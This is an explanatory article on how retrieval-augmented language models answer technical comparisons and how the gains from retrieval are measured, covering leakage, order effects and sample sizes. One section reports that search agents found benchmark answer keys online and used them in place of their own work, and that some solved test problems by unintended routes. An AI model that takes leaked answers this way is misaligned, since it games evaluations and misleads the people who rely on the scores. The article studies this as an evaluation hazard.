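# Retrieved Scientific Papers and the Accuracy of Language Models on Technical Comparisons

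## How a language model uses retrieved papers to compare two options

A technical comparison asks which of two or more options is better by a stated measure, such as which of two drugs lowers blood pressure more. People now ask these questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can answer from what it learned in training, or a search program can first find papers on the subject and add them to the model's input. Evidence is mixed on whether those papers make the model's final choice more accurate.

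Suppose a team wants to adapt RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, to a particular task by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on examples of that task. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers set by its earlier training. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) describes this addition as the scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A, which is added to a weight matrix W. For a 768-by-768 weight matrix and thin matrices of rank 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2 per cent. The team asks which method scores higher on most of three public benchmarks: MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), QNLI (does a passage contain the answer to a question?) and QQP (do two questions posted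 on the website Quora mean the same thing?).

In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran full fine-tuning and LoRA on RoBERTa-base ten times per benchmark. Full fine-tuning averaged 92.4 per cent against LoRA's 91.0 on QNLI, 91.4 against 90.5 on QQP, and 87.4 against 87.0 on MNLI. The correct answer is that full fine-tuning scores slightly higher.

To compare two options, a language model can draw on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever its weights retain from training, and on its context, which is the text it receives as input for one answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and adds the results to the context before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system joined a text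 generator, whose weights they called parametric memory, to a searchable index of Wikipedia, which they called non-parametric memory. They trained the generator together with the part of the search that encodes the question. Many later systems instead add the search results to the input of an existing language model without changing the model.

### From query to verdict

The first step is to turn the team's question into a search query. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) is a system that answers scientific questions from a corpus of 45 million open-access papers. Because some search services handle long questions poorly, it has a language model extract keywords before it calls one such service. For the fine-tuning question, the keywords might be "LoRA", "full fine-tuning" and "RoBERTa". OpenScholar also searches its own corpus with the original question, after cutting each paper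 into 250-word passages and attaching the paper's title to each.

The search itself can work on words or on meanings. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and its standard formula, BM25, remains a baseline for newer methods, as Farivar (2025), in *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval*, explains. For a query Q and a document D, the formula adds up one term for each query word q:

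score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in D, |D| is the document's length, and avgdl is the average document length in the corpus. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few documents contain, so a match on "QNLI" counts for much more than a match on "model". The constant b sets how strongly the formula penalizes long documents, and k₁ sets how quickly repetition stops adding to the score. With k₁ at 0.9, a word that occurs once in a document of average length contributes its IDF times 1. Ten occurrences contribute about 1.74 times the IDF, and the contribution always stays below 1.9 times the IDF.

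BM25 doesn't match synonyms, so a search over titles and abstracts could easily miss the paper that settles the team's question. Its title and abstract contain none of the words "LoRA", "RoBERTa", "MNLI", "QNLI" or "QQP". Chen and his co-authors call the whole family of parameter-efficient methods "PETuning" and spell "finetuning" as one word.

Embedding search deals with this problem by comparing meanings. A neural network called an encoder converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a second encoder does the same for the query. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p), and the search returns the passages with the highest scores. In training, the encoders learn to give a question a high score with a passage that answers it and a low score with other passages. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin,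 Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the benefit with a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is answered by a sentence about the "villain" Sauron. A good encoder could similarly give "LoRA" and "PETuning" nearby vectors. Because the passage vectors do not depend on the query, a system can compute them once and reuse them for every search.

The drawback of this convenience is that the encoder compresses each passage without access to the question. A re-ranker compensates by processing the question and one passage together and giving the pair a relevance score. It is too slow to run on millions of passages, so it works on a shortlist. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019), BM25 retrieves about a thousand candidates, the re-ranker scores each of them, and the top ten or fifty go on to the step that writes the answer. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat!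 2026* (2026) still uses this two-stage approach to match scientific claims on social media to the publications behind them, re-ranking fifty candidates from an embedding search and returning five.

The ranking can depend on more than relevance. Asai and colleagues allow at most three passages per paper and add a bonus for citations. For the team's question, such a bonus would favour the famous paper that introduced LoRA over a less-cited re-examination of similar methods.

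The next steps vary more between systems. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for almost exactly the team's kind of question. It predicts which of two research ideas will win on more benchmarks in a given set. The system fetches fifteen papers per query, downloads each one in full, and has a language model summarise it with the query in view. A model then labels each summary relevant or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. It can also write a new query based on what it has found, which is a form of adaptive retrieval. *Medea*, an AI agent for finding new therapies, works similarly. It extracts search terms from the user's request, queries two scholarly indexes, removes duplicates, checks each paper's relevance and then writes a synthesis.

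In the last step, the language model receives the question, descriptions of the two options and the retrieved material, and chooses the better option. Wen and his co-authors have the model judge each pair twice, once in each order, because models sometimes change their answer when the order changes.

Later systems have mostly made the search longer. *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement from Ai2, the research institute that co-developed OpenScholar, reports that *Nature* had accepted the OpenScholar paper and describes a successor project built around multi-step search.

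### Three ways a comparison can relate to the literature

These steps look much the same for any question, but the results they retrieve depend on whether anyone has already compared the options.

Published studies already cover the comparison the team is asking about, including for many newer models. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) contains 72 matched comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen and Llama models. When published studies already answer a comparison, the system has to find the right study and read it correctly, and anyone can check its verdict against that study.

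Now suppose the team invents a variant of LoRA and wants to know whether it would beat ordinary LoRA on the three benchmarks. No one has run that comparison, so any verdict given before an experiment is a forecast. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, call this task comparative empirical forecasting. A search for the exact comparison would find nothing, so Wen and colleagues direct their system to look for ideas that offer transferable lessons, or to split the new idea into components and search for those. If the team's variant changes how LoRA scales its addition to the weights, papers on scaling may help predict the result, though they do not contain it.

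The team might instead have two written proposals for new fine-tuning methods and ask which is more original, or which better deserves funding. These questions are judged by expert opinion, and no benchmark score can replace it. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging research ideas, uses conference peer review as its standard. It compares ideas only within the same conference and research area, and sorts them into four grades, from papers chosen for a talk or a spotlight down to papers that reviewers clearly rejected. *IdeaReward* concedes that reviews record judgement at the time of submission, while the value of many ideas shows only later. For these questions, retrieval is used instead to find earlier work that makes a proposal less new than it looks. *InnoEval* (2026), a system for evaluating research ideas, gives its search agent the best papers found so far, with the query that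 found each one, and asks for better follow-up queries.

Mule and colleagues point out that an idea can be novel and well argued and still fail in practice, so a model that judges originality well may forecast results badly. The date of the corpus also matters. When LoRA first appeared in 2021, a model would largely have had to forecast how it compared with full fine-tuning on these three benchmarks, but a year later the model could have looked up the answer.

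### Five conditions for retrieval to help

The case for retrieval is that a model lacking a piece of evidence should decide better with the evidence in front of it. For a technical comparison, that argument rests on five conditions:

1. Relevant papers exist and the search finds them.
2. What reaches the context is enough to decide.
3. The findings in the papers are true.
4. The model weighs them correctly.
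5. The model did not already have the answer.

If all five conditions hold, retrieval should correct a wrong verdict. If any of them fails, retrieval may change nothing or do harm, although a model choosing between two options will often be right by luck. If each condition held for 80% of questions, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third of questions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

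There may be no papers on the comparison a user asks about. When Alderete and colleagues reviewed earlier work for their 2026 study, they found none that examined whether the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on the form of answer the model learns to produce. A retrieval system given that question a year earlier would have returned papers on related subjects. Relevant papers may also use different terms from the question. *Delta Tuning* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compared LoRA and similar methods with full fine-tuning on more than 100 language tasks, but it coined the term "delta tuning" for the whole family of methods, and "LoRA" does not appear in its title or abstract.

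The same paper shows that retrieving the right document may not give the model enough information to settle the question. Researchers call retrieved material that does contain enough "sufficient context". The paper's abstract mentions recent studies in which such methods perform "on a par" with full fine-tuning, but its introduction summarises the new experiments and concludes that the methods are "still no match" for it. A system that passes only abstracts to the model would include only the more favourable statement. The abstract of Chen and colleagues supports the right answer by naming full fine-tuning as the best method when training data are plentiful, but only the body of the paper shows that this applies to MNLI, QNLI and QQP. Even a full text may not be enough. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures loss, which reflects how well a model predicts held-out text,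 and a lower loss does not guarantee a higher score on a given benchmark.

Published findings may also be wrong. Several studies of alternatives to full fine-tuning that use less compute used one set of data both to decide when to stop training and to report the final score. This inflates the score, because the stopping point is chosen to suit that set. Chen and his co-authors found this practice in work on adapters and prompt tuning, but not in the original LoRA paper. LoRA comparisons have other weaknesses. In experiments by Alderete and co-workers, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points when the learning rates, which set the size of each training step, were fixed in advance. On one of their two models, the gap closed once the same search procedure chose the rate for both methods. Researchers who tuned the rate for only one method could in good faith report either method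 as the winner, and a language model that trusted their paper would repeat the error.

A language model can misjudge what papers imply even when the papers are sound. In the results of Chen and his co-authors, LoRA averages higher than full fine-tuning across all twelve tasks, 80.3 against 79.4, because it does much better on the tasks with very little training data. A model that relied on this average would choose LoRA, although full fine-tuning is ahead on each of the team's three benchmarks. A model could make a similar mistake with results from other settings. The paper that introduced LoRA reported that it matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, but this is weak evidence about a model as small as RoBERTa-base. Comparing scores from separate papers is also risky, because the papers may differ in data preparation or in how many weights each method trains.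 Wen and colleagues avoid such comparisons for this reason when they build their test questions.

Finally, the model may not need the papers. LoRA is among the best-known methods in the field, and the study that answers the team's question dates from 2022, so a model trained in 2026 has very probably learned from it or from some discussion of it. If the model already knows the right answer, retrieval can only leave that answer unchanged or lead the model to a wrong one, for example by supplying the abstract with "on a par" in it. The reverse problem is leakage, in which the model gets the answer from a document or training text that a fair test would have withheld. To limit leakage, Wen and his co-authors search only for papers published before June 2024, when their base model's training data end.

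## Measuring whether retrieval improved a judgement

Checking the five conditions one by one would be laborious, so researchers usually measure their combined effect. They ask a model a set of questions without retrieved material, a run called the no-retrieval baseline, and then ask it the same questions with the material. The gain is the accuracy in the second run minus the accuracy in the first.

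### What the gain consists of

Suppose the model alone answers a share a of the questions correctly. Retrieval then corrects a share h of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones. The wrong answers make up 1 − a of all questions, so the corrections add (1 − a)h to the accuracy. The right answers make up a, so the spoiled ones take away ad. Every other answer stays as it was, which leaves

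gain = (1 − a)h − ad

The same retrieval can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose it corrects 30 per cent of a model's wrong answers (h = 0.30) and spoils 10 per cent of its right ones (d = 0.10). On 100 comparisons, a model that starts with 50 right has 15 answers corrected and 5 spoiled, a gain of 10 points. A model that starts with 80 right has 6 corrected and 8 spoiled, a loss of 2 points. The two effects cancel when the starting accuracy a equals h/(h + d), which is 75 per cent here.

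The example holds h and d fixed, but they may vary between real models. A stronger model may be better at resisting a misleading paper, which would lower d. The questions it still gets wrong are probably the hardest ones, which would lower h too.

When a comparison has only two options, even worthless papers can raise accuracy. Suppose the retrieved material makes the model switch its verdict on 20 per cent of comparisons, whether or not the verdict was right. The model then corrects 20 per cent of its wrong verdicts (h = 0.20) and reverses 20 per cent of its right ones (d = 0.20), so the gain is 0.20 × (1 − 2a), where a is its accuracy without retrieval. A model at 40 per cent gains 4 points, and a model at 80 per cent loses 12. An improvement from below 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the papers were informative.

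*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on factual questions. Retrieval corrected the answers to 17 per cent of all questions and spoiled 10 per cent, a net gain of 7 points. These figures correspond to (1 − a)h and ad, since they are shares of all questions. The top search result contained the right answer for 88 per cent of the corrected questions but only 14 per cent of the spoiled ones, so much of the damage occurred when the search failed. *Return or Revise?* (2026) covers systems that draft an answer and then revise it with retrieved passages. In one set-up, revision repaired 9.32 per cent of drafts and corrupted 3.05 per cent, a net gain of 6.27 points. Re-ranking the passages led to more repairs but did not reduce the damage.

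*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measures d directly, on scientific questions that take several steps to answer. With retrieval, models lost on average 6.7 per cent of the answers they had got right without any context. At that rate, a model with a baseline accuracy of 80 per cent would lose 5.4 points, and retrieval would have to correct 27 per cent of its wrong answers to break even.

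The measured benefit of retrieval depends on the baseline. The tech news site The Decoder, in *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, describes an experiment from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web. The researchers kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the answer. Without any tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 had correctly answered 44.5 per cent of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. With the emptied search, it correctly answered 8.0 per cent. By the identity, the emptied search must have caused the model to get wrong at least 82 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without tools. Using the emptied search as the baseline would credit a working search with about 36 points that the model could have earned without searching.

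### Asking each comparison in both orders

Wen and colleagues use order-swap scoring, in which a model judges each pair in both orders and a comparison counts as right only if both verdicts are right.

The rule changes what a score of 50 per cent means, because different kinds of guessing now earn different scores.

| Behaviour of the model | Same option chosen in both orders | Order-swap score | Average accuracy over both orders |
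|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses once and keeps to the guess | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Flips a new coin for each order | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Keeps to its verdict 70% of the time, and is right in 60% of those cases | 70% | 42% | 57% |

If each comparison is asked in both orders and counts as correct only when both answers are right, a model that guesses at random has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of scoring. A model that always picks the first option never scores, because it is right in exactly one of the two orders. Neither model uses any information about the question.

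The last row shows why a score of 42 per cent need not mean worse than guessing. In a test by Wen and his co-authors, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0 per cent without retrieval on 600 pairs of research ideas. When a model switches options between the orders, one of its two verdicts is right, so its average accuracy is the order-swap score plus half the share of inconsistent comparisons. A model that scores 42 per cent therefore has an average accuracy above 50 per cent if it is inconsistent on more than 16 per cent of the pairs. If it were fully consistent, the same score would be a sign that something was misleading it, and the score alone can't distinguish these cases.

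Gains are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose retrieval makes the model in the last row give the same verdict in both orders 90 per cent of the time, still with 60 per cent of those verdicts right. Its order-swap score rises 12 points, from 42 to 54, but its average accuracy rises only from 57 to 59. Most of the gain in the order-swap score comes from greater consistency. Consistency has some value to a user, but the model has barely become better at telling which option wins, and a study that reports only the order-swap score will hide this. Reporting the share of consistent verdicts as well, with and without retrieval, would make it visible.

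### When search finds the answer key

Leaked answers can make the gain from retrieval look smaller or larger, depending on how they reach the model. If the training data contained the answers, the baseline score rises and fewer wrong answers remain to correct, so the gain looks smaller than it would on new questions. If the search finds the answers, only the run with retrieval benefits, and the gain looks larger. NIST, the US standards agency, treats this "solution contamination" at evaluation time as separate from contamination of the training data, and notes that it can occur even when the test is newer than the model.

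In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents on general knowledge and science benchmarks. For about 3 per cent of questions, the agents found a copy of the test, including the answers, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In some logs, the agents dropped their own calculation and used the answer they had found. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 per cent. If those are percentage points, the effect on the whole benchmark is roughly half a point. Han and colleagues warn that other sites may hold the same answers.

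The problem is larger for medical exams, which many websites reproduce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tracked Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian entrance exams. After it opened a page with the answer, the accuracy of its provisional answer rose from 19 to 79 per cent by the next step.

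Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4 percentage points on 149 biology and chemistry questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8 per cent on all 149 questions and 20.8 per cent on those where its search never returned benchmark-related pages, a difference of 4 points. The search returned the answer itself for only three questions, and excluding them would lower the overall score to about 23.3 per cent. The 4-point figure is probably an upper estimate, since the questions with and without benchmark-related pages may also differ in difficulty.

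The number of leaked answers is a poor guide to how much leakage raises a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 US medical licensing questions from MedQA. It scored 99 per cent with search and 97 without, so leaks could not have added more than 3 points. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes 11 BrowseComp problems that its agents solved by unintended routes. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved 8, and the overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

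A search restricted to scientific sources can still leak the answers to a test built from scientific papers. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical index PubMed, leaked none of the 100 MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78 per cent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Most benchmarks of technical comparisons also come from papers, so they face the same risk.

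### Searching as if it were last year

Leakage does the most damage when a test asks for a forecast of something that has since happened. Researchers like such tests because they can score them immediately. For the test to be fair, the search must return only what was available when the question was open, so researchers usually filter results by date.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well date filters keep out later information. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41 per cent a page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 per cent. Some pages had changed since their stated date, and others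 showed old articles beside new headlines. A page could also reveal the answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

A model then forecast 93 of the questions and was scored with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without retrieval, 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages. Retrieval appeared to more than halve the error, but almost all of the improvement came from leaks. At least one page revealed the answer to each of the 93 questions, so leaks would inflate accuracy less over a full set of questions.

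In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided relying on date filters by saving what four search services returned while questions on prediction markets, where people bet on events, were still open. For 60 questions, they repeated some of the searches with date filters after the outcome was known. The filtered results from one service all but stated the outcome for 92 per cent of the questions. A Gemini model scored 0.224 on the results saved live, 0.137 on filtered results from one service and 0.080 on filtered results from another, where lower scores are better. The market prices scored 0.176 on the full set of questions, so a test that relied on the filtered results would have shown the model easily beating the market.

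Evidence without leakage still helped here, unlike in the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 0.260 with no evidence to 0.217 with the saved evidence. Some retrieval gains in forecasting are therefore real, but they are much smaller than those leakage can produce.

Even a perfect date filter does not prevent every leak. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that current search engines rank old pages using later information. When they searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19. A search for papers could leak similarly if it ranks them by current citation counts, because methods that turn out to work attract more citations.

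The choice of questions can also leak answers. If a test contains only questions that have already been settled, a model can sometimes deduce the answer from that fact. Paleka et al. found this flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset. In tests of research ideas, novelty is a similar clue, because papers tend to report new methods that beat old ones. Wen et al. removed dates from their descriptions of the ideas and checked that accuracy did not depend on whether the newer idea had won.

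Revisions to data can also leak later information into a test. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-examined an AI system that seemed to improve on forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions. They attribute the improvement to leakage, because the test used hospital figures that included later revisions. Preprints pose a similar risk, since a paper with an early date may contain results added in a later version.

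### Keeping the answer out

The simplest remedy is a date cut-off, like the one Wen sets on the papers his system can search. A cut-off is safer for a collection of papers than for the open web, where pages change without notice. It must also account for what the model learned in training. Paleka and his co-authors regard a developer's stated training cut-off as a guideline and recommend the model's release date as the safe limit.

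A stricter remedy is to exclude the papers from which the questions come. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) used this remedy in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* for EvalCast, a test in which a model predicts scores on AI benchmarks from a written description of each benchmark. They first let GPT-5 use its built-in web search, but an audit found that about 70 per cent of the source papers had become identifiable, although the descriptions left out the benchmarks' names. This didn't prove that the model had read the scores in those papers, but the researchers could not rule it out. They replaced the web search with their own tool, which searches a preprint server and removes each question's source papers by their identifiers. A smaller risk remains, because a later paper may repeat the excluded result in its own tables.

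Switching search off prevents anything from reaching a model through retrieval, but it also means the test can't measure a search system. The test can still show whether evidence helps if people supply the evidence. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, with and without relevant background that experts had written for each question. This comparison measures how much good evidence helps a model when someone has already found it.

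The strongest protection against leakage is to collect the model's verdict before the answer is public. Park and his co-authors had models predict 79 results from 52 new papers soon after release, before outside search engines had indexed them, and discarded any prediction where the search had retrieved the target paper. Errors were about the same as on older papers, which suggests that leakage did not drive the earlier results. Wen and his co-authors tested their system on 33 pairs built from unpublished projects. *ForecastGym* offers a compromise by saving searches that researchers can reuse for later models, but Tao and colleagues evaluate a model only on questions that opened after its release.

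No single remedy prevents every kind of leakage. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that studies list the leakage routes that remain open. This would at least let readers judge whether a reported gain is likely to be too large or too small.

### How many comparisons are enough

Even a clean test can mislead if it is small. For an accuracy p measured on n independent comparisons, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

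p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is about ±10 points for 92 pairs and ±4 points for 600. A score of 55 per cent on 92 pairs could therefore come from consistent guessing, while the same score on 600 pairs is probably better than guessing. Wen's system scored 63.6 per cent on the 33 unpublished pairs, with a margin of about ±16 points, so guessing remains possible there too.

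Chance does not explain every discrepancy, though. Elsewhere in the paper by Wen and his co-authors, GPT-4.1 scores 51.4 and 51.9 per cent before fine-tuning, nearly ten points above its 42.0 on the 600 pairs. This gap suggests a difference in prompt or set-up, and a reader could easily mistake it for a gain from retrieval. The baseline therefore has to use the same questions, prompt and scoring rule as the run with retrieval.

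The interval for a gain needs a different calculation because both runs use the same questions. Only answers that changed between right and wrong count. If retrieval had no net effect, each of these changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a loss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If retrieval corrects 15 answers out of 100 and spoils 5, the probability is about 0.04, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a gain. If it corrects 35 and spoils 25, the gain is still 10 points, but the probability is about 0.25. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) uses this test to compare a model that retrieves material while it reasons with the same model without retrieval, on the same problems and with the same computing budget.

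Small losses are much harder to establish. In the earlier example, a model with a baseline of 80 per cent lost 2 points. On 600 comparisons, the 95 per cent interval for that loss is about ±3 points, so it includes zero. Excluding zero would take roughly 1,340 comparisons. Benchmarks of a few hundred questions can therefore show that retrieval helps a weak model, but will usually miss modest harm to a strong one.

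Another reason estimates of d lack data is that retrieval can only spoil answers that were right without it. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of stored notes that AI agents reuse, the model was right without the note in only 16 of the cases where the note contained the answer. The note spoiled 2 of these answers, or 12.5 per cent (interval 3.5 to 36 per cent). According to the paper, a sample this small could detect only a harm rate of 44 per cent or more.

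The arithmetic also assumes that the questions are independent, and they often aren't. *ForecastGym* has 614 saved sets of evidence but only 150 questions, so Tao and colleagues average within each question before calculating intervals across questions. Pairs of research ideas need the same care. Wen and his co-authors form pairs only within a paper, and pairs from the same paper share its authors, experimental set-up and any mistakes, so 600 such pairs may carry less information than the formula assumes.

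## Comparisons that published studies already answer

Retrieval improves accuracy most on questions that published studies already answer, particularly when a single paper contains the answer and the model did not learn it in training. It helps less when the model did learn the answer, and errors become common when several studies report conflicting results.

### Questions that one paper settles

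Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions, to design PaperQA2, an AI agent that searches papers (*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*). Experts wrote the questions about obscure findings in very recent papers. Each answer had to appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The researchers then removed any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source. The questions need not be technical comparisons, but answering them also requires finding the right paper and reading a result from it.

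PaperQA2 turns a question into a keyword search, cuts the papers it finds into passages and ranks the passages with an embedding search. A language model then summarises the top passages as they relate to the question and scores their relevance. PaperQA2 can also search again with new keywords or follow citations to other papers. It used about 14.5 papers per question.

Models could decline a question by choosing "insufficient information", so the researchers reported both accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. PaperQA2 declined 21.9 per cent of the questions and reached 66.0 per cent accuracy and 85.2 per cent precision. Nine paid participants who held or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science answered the same kind of question, with about a week and full internet access. They reached 67.7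 per cent accuracy and 73.8 per cent precision. PaperQA2 was therefore about as accurate as the experts and was wrong less often when it gave an answer. Someone choosing between two treatments may prefer such a tool to one that always gives a verdict.

Every system with retrieval except Elicit, a commercial research assistant, beat the leading models without retrieval on both scores. That advantage may not carry over to ordinary questions. The rules for writing LitQA2 questions exclude almost everything a model could have learned from a second source, so the baseline is low by design, and by the gain identity a low baseline favours retrieval.

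Skarlinski and colleagues also checked whether they had tuned the agent to its test. They wrote 101 of the questions after most of the engineering was complete, and PaperQA2 did about as well on these as on the other 147. The summarising step helped only when a strong model did it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote the summaries, accuracy was lower than with no summaries.

Developers still use LitQA2 in safety assessments. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a coding model from Meta on LitQA2, first with no documents and then with PaperQA2 and a collection of all the papers behind the questions. Tools raised the scores greatly, and LitQA2 was the only biology test in the assessment on which at least one model did as well as human experts or better. But the small collection always contained the answer, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what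 a search of the whole literature would give.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 1,900 biology tasks, including 168 questions called LitQA3, a harder successor to LitQA2. Models must write their own answers to the LitQA3 questions, so they can no longer guess from a list of options. Some of the questions are reworded from LitQA2, but most are new. FutureHouse, which built PaperQA2, helped create the test.

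Web search and code tools substantially helped leading models on LitQA3 and on similar questions about patents and clinical trials, but helped less when the answer was in a paper's supplementary files. Laurent and colleagues also tested how well models read tables and figures, using three versions of the task. The model received an image of the table in the easiest version, the whole paper in the next, and only the question in the hardest, where it had to find the paper itself. Scores fell at each step. This matters for technical comparisons because the deciding numbers are often in a table, and a model may retrieve the right paper but miss the relevant row.

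### A large gain from five papers

The biggest gain over a no-retrieval baseline in this group of studies comes from cosmology. Xu, Bolliet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery in Astrophysics*, tested nine systems on 105 questions they wrote from five highly cited papers. One cosmologist graded all 945 answers by hand. The best system, which used OpenAI's search tool and GPT-4.1, got 91.4 per cent right.

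The study's only no-retrieval baseline used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 17 of the 105 questions correctly (16.2 per cent). The same model got between 89 and 91 right (84.8 to 86.7 per cent) in three systems that gave it passages from the five papers, a gain of about 70 points. Xu and colleagues did not run GPT-4.1 without retrieval, so its gain from retrieval is unknown. With 105 questions, the margin of error on its 91.4 per cent is about ±5 points, so the gap between the best system and the Gemini ones could be chance.

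Several features of the design favoured retrieval. The corpus held only the five papers that contained the answers, and many questions named the paper they came from. Most systems retrieved 20 passages of up to 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each, so the model could receive up to 100,000 tokens, possibly a large part of the corpus. Researchers normally search thousands of papers with questions that don't mention the source, and Xu and colleagues expect worse performance in that setting.

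The prompts may also have lowered the baseline score. Gemini had to answer in one or two sentences when it worked without documents, and the grader marked an answer wrong if it left out any core concept. The systems with retrieval had no such length limit, except for a version of PaperQA2 that retrieved less and answered in a sentence or two. That version scored 73.3 per cent, against 81.9 for the standard one. If brevity caused all of that difference, it lowered the score by under 9 points, far too little to explain a gain of 70.

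Perplexity, a commercial system that searches the open web, scored only 17.1 per cent, about the same as Gemini with no documents. Xu and colleagues conclude that unfiltered web search is not enough for expert questions. They told Perplexity to use only the five named papers and to answer in at most three sentences, which may partly explain the low score. The result does at least show that web access did not guarantee that the model received the relevant passage.

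### Longer answers from several papers

Asai and colleagues designed OpenScholar for questions that need more than one source. To test it, they collected 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine, with 208 long answers. Adding the OpenScholar pipeline to OpenAI's GPT-4o improved the correctness of its answers by 12 per cent. Ai2 gives the same figure for the computer-science part of the test.

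This gain comes from more than retrieval, because the pipeline also has the model criticise its draft and revise it up to three times. A model without documents might recover some of the 12 per cent by revising alone. The comparisons with other systems also vary between sources. The preprint's abstract reports that OpenScholar's small model is 5 per cent ahead of GPT-4o and 7 per cent ahead of PaperQA2, while Ai2 gives 6.1 and 5.5 per cent.

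The clearest benefit was in citations: GPT-4o alone invented 78 to 90 per cent of its references, whereas OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with experts' answers. They preferred GPT-4o with OpenScholar to the human answer 70 per cent of the time, against about 32 per cent for GPT-4o alone. Preferences between long answers depend on coverage and organisation as well as truth, and a well-organised review can still be wrong about which option is better. By February 2026, when Ai2 announced the *Nature* version, GPT-4o was well behind the best models, so the gain today could be quite different.

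### A dispute over medical questions

The most direct disagreement about the value of retrieval is in medicine. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues introduced MedRAG, a toolkit for medical retrieval, and MIRAGE, a benchmark for testing it, and reported that retrieval raised accuracy by up to 18 per cent. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of combinations and found changes mostly within 1 to 2 points. The table shows both designs as the 2026 paper describes them.

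| | MedRAG on MIRAGE (2024) | Nourbakhsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly large: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B |
| Questions | Five multiple-choice sets | Three multiple-choice and seven open-ended sets |
| Set-ups | 41 combinations of corpus, retriever and model | Four corpora and four retrievers for each of five models |
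| Baseline | Chain-of-thought prompting (the model reasons in writing before it answers) | The question alone |
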